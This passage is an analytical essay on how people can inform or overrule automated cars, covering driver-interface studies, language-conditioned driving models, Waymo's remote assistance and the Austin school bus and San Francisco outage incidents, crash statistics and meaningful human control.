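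In *Strong Together* (2020), the driver starts the exchange. Twenty-four people sat in a simulated car that stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian who did not intend to cross. Later, the car waited for a gap in oncoming traffic to turn left. Participants tried four arrangements: leaving everything to the car, taking over with a lever, pressing "Go" or "Stop" on a screen, and a longer dialogue in which the car explained what it was waiting for and asked a question.

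| Arrangement | Whole drive (seconds) | Sense of autonomy (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 185 | 1.65 |
| Driver takes over | 140 | 4.28 |
| Go and Stop buttons | 139 | 3.76 |
| Dialogue | 152 | 3.85 |

Using the buttons was as quick as taking over, and the car kept driving. At the crossing, the dialogue took 24 seconds and the buttons took 13, and some participants called the dialogue complicated. The time saved compared with the car alone is less meaningful, because the researchers had programmed the car to wait 30 seconds there. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements.

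The car in *Strong Together* would not carry out an unsafe choice, so it waited if the driver chose a gap that was too small. This protects people from their own mistakes, but it may be why participants felt less autonomous with the buttons than with the lever. One complained that the buttons gave only an illusion of control. Still, the driver at the crossing gave the car useful information by indicating that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross, and the car could still brake if the pedestrian stepped out.

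### Talking to the car in 2026

Speech can convey facts that no button covers, and companies and researchers are now trying to connect it to driving. Tesla owners can already ask Grok, a chatbot, to add a stop or change the route, but it can't yet tell FSD how to drive. In June, Elon Musk said spoken control of FSD was about three months away, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出*, 2026). In July, the head of Tesla's AI work said the company was "working on it" (IT之家, *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶*, 2026). The feature does not seem to have reached customers by early December. Meanwhile, a driver who wants FSD to take a different turning can switch on the indicator early, which sometimes works.

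The planned commands include turning left at the next stop sign and parking away from other cars. These tell the car what to do, but they don't give it facts, such as a lane closure, that it would have to combine with its own predictions. Owners who use voice commands will also still have to watch the road. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, that Tesla was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars next year, so the version now on sale still needs an attentive driver.

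Researchers are working on a more general approach, the vision-language-action model, which is a single network that takes in camera images and text and produces a driving path. An end-to-end network may have no explicit *p* for a person to correct, but this kind at least lets the person give it a sentence. The sentence may not affect the driving, and an experiment can easily make it look as if it does, because a car that turns left after someone says "turn left" might have turned left anyway.

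*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running each scene twice with opposite instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight on", when both are safe and possible. A car that always turns left completes half the instructions but passes none of the pairs. Among the main models tested in the CARLA driving simulator, 93.2 per cent of successful runs were paired with a failure under the opposite instruction. Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, had a perfect safety score in reconstructions of real scenes but passed none of the pairs. No model tested in CARLA could complete both halves of a pair in all three wordings of the instructions. The results date from October 2026, so weak control by language is still a problem in current models.

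The same method could test for a context gap directly. Researchers would run the same scene twice, tell the car that the lane round the bend is closed in the first run and open in the second, and check whether it slows down only in the first. You et al. tested instructions about what to do, which are easier for the car because it doesn't have to infer what to do from a fact.

In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) tested free-form instructions on 849 recorded scenes from real roads. People had looked at each recording and written what they would have said to a taxi driver to produce that movement. The researchers gave these instructions to an open-source driving model, told it to follow the passenger unless it was unsafe, and measured how far its planned path was from the human driver's.

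Instructions prevented some absurd plans, mostly in scenes where the car should have stayed still. With about twenty scenes with extreme errors excluded, the average instruction made the plans just under 2 per cent worse, even though it described what the driver went on to do. The best instruction for each scene made them 5.1 per cent better, but that figure probably overstates the benefit. The model's output varies from run to run, so picking the best of several attempts would improve the score somewhat even if the wording made no difference. Instructions of four words or fewer did worst, which is a problem because a passenger in a hurry may not have time to say more.

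Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues chose a small, old model because it was free to use and easy to run. It took about 20 minutes per clip, which is far too slow for a moving car. Newer models will follow such sentences better and faster, but a good score on recorded scenes will still not show that a car changes its driving when the passenger says something different.

### Speaking early enough

Saying "the right lane is closed round the bend" takes three to four seconds at the rate of speech assumed earlier for takeover messages. In that time the car gains about 40 of the 110 metres between it and the truck. If the commuter speaks at once and the car understands her immediately, it can still brake gently. By the end of an exchange as long as those in the experiment by Walch and colleagues, the car would be alongside the truck. The Honda researchers used speech in an earlier prototype, but replaced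 it with the double tap because participants said speech could be too slow when one vehicle was closing quickly on another.

The commuter can avoid the rush by telling the car before she sets off. Her message then needs to include a place, a time and a source, as in "I saw the right lane closed after the bend at eight this morning", so that the car can give it less weight as the day goes on. "Slow down near the bend" has no time or source, so the car could not tell when the instruction had stopped being useful.

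She may not know whether the closure is already on the car's map. If it is, telling the car wastes only a few seconds, while taking the wheel adds the risk of two handovers. The car should still acknowledge the message and show whether the closure was already on its map. Without a reply, people will repeat themselves, as some of Honda's participants did, or stop giving warnings.

A redundant message can do harm if the car counts it as new evidence. Suppose a traffic feed has led the car to estimate a 40 per cent chance of a closure, and the commuter reports the closure after reading the same feed. If the car treats her report as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, its estimate rises to 87 per cent. Slowing down is worthwhile at either figure, but a detour with the penalties used earlier is worthwhile only above 50 per cent, so the car would leave the motorway because it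 had counted one report twice. It therefore needs to record whether she saw the cones or read about them.

### Whose advice a car should take

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises the problem of bad advice in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an essay about his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He imagines a car full of teenagers shouting instructions as a prank, and a passenger with dementia telling the car to go the wrong way down a one-way street. He asks whether a car should check that the person talking to it has a driving licence, and whether someone without one would be driving illegally by giving it detailed advice.

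The recommended action matters more than who recommends it. Slowing down behind the truck was the better choice whenever the chance of a lane closure exceeded about 1.5 per cent, so the car should slow down even for an unreliable passenger's warning if at least two such warnings in a hundred are true. If the teenagers are lying, the trip takes a little longer. A false warning does more harm when a company passes it on to its whole fleet, so the company should wait for another report.

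Advice to be less careful needs much better evidence than advice to be more careful. If a passenger says that the cones are left over from last week and the lane is open, the car should stay out of the lane until its own sensors or a reliable report confirms this. The same principle applies to live data about road works. But the car can't simply obey every request for caution, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. If a passenger shouts "Stop!", the car should treat it as a warning of danger and brake as hard as the traffic behind allows.

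Some useful advice involves breaking a rule. Brooks once drove to the end of his one-way street and found that road works had closed the only legal way out, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He would have expected an automated car to do the same if he had told it to. A car that refuses every unlawful instruction would stay stuck there, but if it obeyed them all, it would also take the passenger with dementia the wrong way down an open street. The car could allow the manoeuvre if it has detected the blockage itself, the way is clear and it can move at walking pace. Otherwise, it could ask a remote assistant to confirm.

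A licence is relevant only to some of these cases. It is evidence that a person can handle a car and knows the rules, and reporting a flooded road requires neither. A 12-year-old who has just cycled through the water may be the best source in the car. The passenger with dementia may also be right about the flood, even if a relative has to approve changes of destination. Judging whether a gap in the traffic is big enough takes a driver's skill, but a car with a safety veto like the one in *Strong Together* assesses the gap itself. A licence also does not guarantee good advice, since all ten people who approved unlawful manoeuvres in the experiment by Walch and colleagues had one.

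## Remote assistance: answering the car's questions from a distance

A driverless car may be empty, or its passenger may be a tourist who doesn't know the area, so the companies that run these cars employ remote assistants to respond to requests for help around the clock. The assistants are trained, licensed and drug-tested, so they are unlikely to give prank instructions. But they work far from the road and usually see it for the first time when a request arrives.

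### What the assistant sees and may answer

A car may reach road works where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and its software can't determine which lane they close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses this example to explain how its cars ask for help. The car sends a question to an assistant, who can watch and rewind live video from the outside cameras and view a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. The assistant may mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to consider. Marking a lane as closed gives the car a fact or a conclusion about the scene, while the other two responses give it a plan.

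Seven American companies described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, which his office published together. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its assistants to information and advice, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve choices outside the car's normal driving behaviour.

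The automated driving system stays in charge while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the system resolves the question before the answer comes. The system can also reject the advice. In one Waymo video, a car delays a proposed manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path.

Remote driving differs from answering a car's questions because a person steers and brakes over a video link and needs to see the road with almost no delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car covers about four metres in that time. Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering or braking commands. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph,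 but has never used it outside training. Tesla's remote assistants can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph.

The safety researcher Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. His argument is reasonable when an assistant's answer determines whether a stationary car moves, even though the assistant doesn't touch the controls.

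### What a person in another state knows

Assistants have a general understanding of people and roads. They know that a driver unloading a sofa will block the lane for several minutes, and that a row of cones still closes a lane when one has fallen over. The evidence for such conclusions is usually in the video, which the car also has, so remote assistance mostly makes up for inference gaps.

Remote assistance does much less for context gaps. Waymo's assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. They work as a common pool, so an assistant may get one question from Miami and the next from Phoenix. Waymo trains them on local road rules, but they won't learn from that training which junctions have a Pittsburgh left or where a crew was digging this morning.

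Remote assistants also haven't seen the minutes before the car's question. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously, so they have to build their situation awareness from scratch each time. They can rewind the video to see some of what happened, but the car and the traffic behind it may have to wait while they do. Waymo assesses its assistants on speed as well as correctness, which gives them a reason not to look back for long.

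Remote assistants may also lack sound. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, lets its assistants hear what the car's system hears, whereas Waymo's account of its tools mentions only video and the drawing. Without sound, an assistant could miss an approaching siren or an officer shouting at the car to back up. Motional's assistants can't hear cabin audio, so they wouldn't hear a passenger say that the road ahead is flooded.

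A passenger can sometimes call for help instead. ABC15 interviewed Joel Ricks Johnson, who has documented more than 170 Waymo rides. On one of them, he called rider support from the back seat when cones kept the car from completing a right turn. A call like this can give the centre local knowledge, but that helps the car only if the person who answers can pass it on in a form the car accepts.

Remote staff can also do things that a car can't. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still hit a pupil, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

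### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The Austin school bus case of 12 January 2026 shows what can happen when the remote assistant knows no more than the car. At about 7:55 that morning, in clear weather, a bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so drivers coming the other way had to stop too.

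An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed in the lane to its right before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

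The third premise of the argument for executive control is that a person has some of the context the system lacks. This assistant apparently had none of that context, because the lights and stop arms were on a nearby object that the car could see better than the assistant in Michigan could.

Investigators have not yet explained the assistant's answer. Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated pictures. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines. Ordinary transmission delay is also a poor explanation, because it is typically about 0.15 seconds from Waymo's American centres and a bus keeps its signals on for much longer. The assistant may have seen four cars drive past and taken this as a sign that the bus wasn't loading.

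A calculation with invented numbers shows how cautiously a car should treat such an answer. Suppose that passing a bus while children are boarding, with its signals active, has a penalty of 100, and waiting for a bus with its signals off has a penalty of 1. The car should go only if the odds that the signals are active are below 1 to 100. It starts out 90 per cent sure that they are active, or odds of 9 to 1. An assistant who is right 98 per cent of the time then says they are off. This divides the odds by 49, which leaves about a 16 per cent chance that the signals are active, so the car should stay where it is. If a second, equally accurate assistant whose errors are independent gave the same answer, the odds would fall to about 1 to 270, and the car could go.

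A question this serious should go to two people, which would add little work because it comes up so rarely. They should view the scene separately, preferably through different cameras, because two people who see the same misleading picture may make the same mistake.

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is believable when the sensors can check the advice, as with the cyclist, but much harder to believe when the car asked because its own evidence was inconclusive. The car could still refuse to move on the basis of a single answer, but it would need a rule for how much evidence each kind of answer requires.

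In Austin, other people had useful context that the car and its remote assistant lacked. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. A live bus position would have given both the car and the assistant good reason to expect children at that stop. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

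### Whether the earlier fix worked

A month before this incident, Waymo had recalled its software for a different fault involving school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. A car yielding to a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road because the software wrongly determined that the car was in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

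On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether that remedy was adequate. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

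The January incident happened after the update, but it is weak evidence that the update failed, because the car stayed where it was until a remote assistant told it that the signals were off. Even perfect software for detecting when a car is in a bus's way would not have prevented the incident, so NHTSA needs to know which of the later violations followed an assistant's answer.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports relied on people who happened to see a violation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

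### Senator Markey's investigation

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two weeks later, reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants are in the Philippines, and a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

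Markey's office found that Waymo is the only company in the group that uses overseas assistants, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants hold no US licence. Waymo replied that its Philippine staff need a local licence, a clean driving record and good English, and that it retrains all its assistants every six months.

Moving the work to the United States would do little to close context gaps. Somebody in Michigan remembers no more about a street in Austin than somebody in the Philippines. A US licence matters more for inference, since school bus rules differ between countries and an American driver has had to learn the US ones. But the wrong answer in Austin came from Michigan, so location and licensing can't be the whole problem.

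The investigation also compared transmission delays. The figures below are one-way and exclude the time a person needs to look at the scene and reply.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | not published |
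| Zoox | not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

Markey's office objected that each company appears to set its own limit, because no federal standard exists. A common limit would be sensible for Tesla's remote driving. But for questions and answers, the delay differs between Waymo's centres by only a tenth of a second, in an exchange that lasts several seconds. Zoox similarly replied that its cars don't depend on an assistant to avoid a collision and won't act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what is on the road.

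None of the seven would tell Markey how often its cars receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its system, because the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility argued that companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. Motional did say that static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. Those are shares of an undisclosed total, so they show that the mix of questions has changed but not whether the number has fallen.

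California has since made part of Waymo's figure public. The state data that Hubbard reported work out to about 1.2 stops a minute for remote help. Questions that cars settled without stopping would add to that. The number can't be compared across companies, but a regulator can follow it over time and ask whether the remote assistance team is large enough.

In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard, but he asked the agency to investigate how companies use them. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for delays and for assistants' location and qualifications, and would require companies to report on their operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

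### When hundreds of cars ask at once

If there are 1.2 stops a minute and each takes an assistant one minute, only one or two people are busy at a time, so a team of 70 looks generous. But cars in the same city can all run into the same problem at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation first. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it adopted these checks out of caution when its service was small. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in questions created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

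City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

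A simple queue shows why a team that copes easily on most days can fail so badly. Suppose ten assistants serve 300 cars and each answer takes half a minute, so the team can give 20 answers a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one question an hour, so the team receives five a minute on average. If the cars send their questions independently, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 23 years.

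Now the power fails, and every car has a question after every five minutes of driving. At first they send 60 questions a minute, three times as many as the team can answer, so the queue grows until 200 cars are stuck in it. The 100 cars still driving then send 20 questions a minute, which the team can just handle. Each car drives for five minutes, then waits ten for an answer. Two thirds of the fleet is standing still, even though every assistant is working without a break and every answer may be correct.

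Doubling the team would cut the wait to two and a half minutes and leave 100 cars stopped. Halving the number of requests would also leave 100 stopped, but for five minutes each. A team of 30 could just keep up, but on an ordinary day at least 27 of them would usually have nothing to do.

Real conditions were worse than this in some ways. Smith noticed in pictures of the event that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't act on its answer while the car ahead is still waiting for one, so the order of the answers matters. He argues that remote assistance that treats each car independently may struggle to clear such a jam.

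People who had relevant context also found it hard to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. A firefighter who needs a street cleared knows something that a car can't detect. California's new rule addresses this by requiring that a remote operator be reachable within 30 seconds, but it will be hardest to meet when hundreds of cars also need help.

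Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The queue supports his view, since a check that is sensible for one car can stop a whole fleet. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded.

Waymo's main remedy was to tell its cars about the outage. A single dark signal is ambiguous because the lamp may have failed or the cameras may not be picking it up. If the power is out across the district, the signal is far more likely to be off. Knowing about the outage changes the car's decision, so this was a context gap, and because all the cars lacked the same fact, one message can replace hundreds of answers from remote assistance. Wang quotes Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, as saying that the company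 can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

Remote assistance depends on a working connection. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do so more widely. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Companies say that a car without a connection will find a safe place to stop, but hundreds of cars doing so at once could fill the streets that ambulances need.

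Outsiders can't easily judge how well Waymo has prepared. In January it declined to give state regulators the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the city's hearing in March, Waymo's representatives would not give the ratio of assistants to cars, SFCTA reported, although the company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 and keeps its February ratio, it will need about 470 assistants on duty. It expects to need proportionally fewer, because its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

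### The questions a car doesn't send

A car requests help only when its software detects uncertainty. In the school bus violations that led to the 2025 recall, the software had determined that the car should move, so nothing prompted a request. Similarly, a car that has failed to recognise a closed freeway lane won't request help identifying which lane is closed.

Making the cars request help more readily would catch some of these errors, but it would also lengthen the queue in the next power cut. It wouldn't help with the truck on the motorway, because the car has detected nothing that would prompt a request. Learning to defer has the same limitation.

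An assistant won't notice the problem unprompted either. Each of Waymo's 70 assistants in February would have had to follow 43 cars at once to watch the whole fleet continuously. Even someone watching only the commuter's car would see an open lane and a truck moving steadily along it.

The centre can still help if someone else, such as the road crew or the commuter, reports the closure. Staff could then send the report to every car heading for that bend, as Waymo now does with power cuts, even if no car has requested help and no assistant has seen the truck.

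## Who should have the last word, and who answers for the result

Final authority is the power to settle a disagreement between a person and the car. For example, a commuter may tell the car about the closed lane, but the car keeps its speed. The car might have a newer report that the crew has left, or its planner might give her message too little weight.

A passenger sometimes knows more than the car. She may remember where a road crew was working, for example, which is a good reason to build a car that can accept her report. Letting her overrule the car is a separate decision, because final authority also covers disagreements in which she is wrong. Similarly, a surgeon must take into account an allergy that a patient reports, and the patient can refuse the operation, but she doesn't get to choose the dose of anaesthetic. Whether the passenger should have the last word depends on whether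 she or the car does better when they disagree, and on who gets hurt when she is wrong, since pedestrians never agreed to rely on her judgement.

### What the crash figures show

The strongest evidence against giving her the last word is the safety record of cars whose passengers can't drive them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports that they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, regardless of fault, and estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

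Outside researchers using another method also found a large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

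Insurance claims are a third source. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, using claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The study also compared those cars with recent human-driven models, many of which have automatic braking and other safety aids.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
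|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury | 81% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claim | 88% (86% against newer cars) |
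| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claim | 92% (90% against newer cars) |

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS researchers use only police reports, from an urban area that includes Oakland. Even against their much lower benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco figure of 0.67 would be about half the human rate. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

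Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a crash can't hurt passengers who aren't there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28 per cent of driverless-car crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of crashes involving human-driven cars. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised their share to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. They don't affect how many crashes happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its figure for airbag deployments is as good as its figure for injuries.

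Some limits are harder to adjust for. Both Waymo's comparison and the IIHS one exclude freeways, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

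The human benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. These benchmarks are the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make a city safer, but a sober commuter who remembers a road closure may be much better than the average driver at that spot. Waymo's cars could also call on remote assistants, so their record already includes some human help. None of these studies compares a car driving alone with the same car carrying a passenger who can overrule it, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding who should have the last word.

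### How a good average can hide a bad failure

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety officials, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge automated cars on millions of miles of data instead of "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging overall risk, but a fleet with an excellent average can still handle one rare situation very badly.

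For example, suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary driving, and an automated car has 0.8. Once every 100,000 miles, each meets an unreported closure behind a bend. A person who knows about the closure crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, and the car crashes in 1 of every 50. These encounters add 0.01 to the human rate and 0.2 to the car's, bringing the totals to 4.01 and 1. The car is about four times as safe overall, but 20 times as likely to crash at the closure.

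Crashes would quadruple if people drove the whole way because of the closures, but would fall by 19% if they overruled the car only at the closures. The car's average record is therefore a strong argument against taking over because of a general feeling that one drives better, but a weak argument against acting on a specific fact, such as a closure.

Needless overrides can soon cancel this gain. A correct override cuts the chance of a crash by 19 in 1,000, but a commuter who travels 10,000 miles a year will meet the closure only about once a decade. If each needless override raises the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000, about two a year are enough to cancel the gain.

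The real crash data suggest that passengers could prevent few of the crashes Waymo's cars still have. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or about one every 5 million miles. In Waymo's newer data, nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, and a passenger can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

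Crash rates leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without a collision, and the one that passed the school bus in Austin didn't hit anyone. The good crash figures also cover other roads, so they don't conflict with California's freeway ban. The ban shows that a regulator can respond to a rare failure by keeping the cars away from where it happens, without asking passengers to spot it.

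### Responding to human reasons

Some people would object to leaving passengers without a veto even if that were safer, because no human would seem to be in charge. The idea of meaningful human control addresses this worry. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions and morally responsible for them.

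In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, so that its behaviour can be traced to someone who can answer for it.

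*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature. A car that tracks the reasons for caution should slow down when those reasons apply and keep going when they don't.

By this standard, a context gap is a tracking failure, because the car holds its speed whether or not the lane behind the bend is closed. Its designers built the reason for slowing down into the planner as a penalty, but the car lacks the information that the lane is closed, so the planner doesn't apply the penalty. An inference gap is also a tracking failure, and so is a planner that gives too little weight to a line of cones.

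Repairing this failure doesn't require giving the passenger final authority. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) explain in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that the two conditions don't depend on a particular person operating the vehicle. If the car slows down because it received the road crew's report, it has responded to the right reason, even with nobody inside. Tracking therefore supports letting people send facts to the car more than it supports giving the passenger a veto.

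Another problem is whose reasons count. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts a video of an automated car behind a cyclist moving at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first and allowed some flexibility about the traffic rule.

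If the passenger had the last word, the car would respond to her hurry, and the cyclist would have no say. But she might also know that tractors pull out of a gate just beyond the visible stretch of road, which should stop the car from overtaking however late she is. A well-designed car would give full weight to that knowledge and much less to her wish to arrive on time.

Tracing is difficult for a different reason. It requires someone who understands the system, and the person using it may not. Calvert and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots had to deal with an automatic control system that they didn't understand and didn't know was installed. A commuter at least knows that her car drives itself, but she usually can't tell which closures are on its map or how the car would respond to one, so she is a poor candidate for this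 role.

It makes more sense to hold the engineers and managers responsible for the result. In the Austin school bus case, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, but somebody at the company had decided that a single answer was enough to send the car past the bus. That person could have weighed the risk in advance, with more information than the assistant had in those few seconds.

### When the supervisor is there to take the blame

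Keeping a person nominally in charge can protect a company more than it protects anyone on the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

Calvert and colleagues describe how, in cars, the manufacturer and the law may expect a driver to intervene in an emergency when no ordinary person could do so in time. A driver as slow to take over as the slowest in Eriksson's study is then formally responsible for a crash she had no real chance of preventing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. By that rule, a company that wants to hold drivers responsible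 for the first ten seconds of an emergency has to show that drivers can cope with those seconds.

The aftermath of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe is the usual example. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, the only criminal sentence in the case. She was far from blameless, but Uber's staff had built in the braking delay and seldom checked on their operators, and they had earlier and longer chances to prevent the death.

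Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and the driver two thirds responsible. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, and was reaching for his dropped phone.

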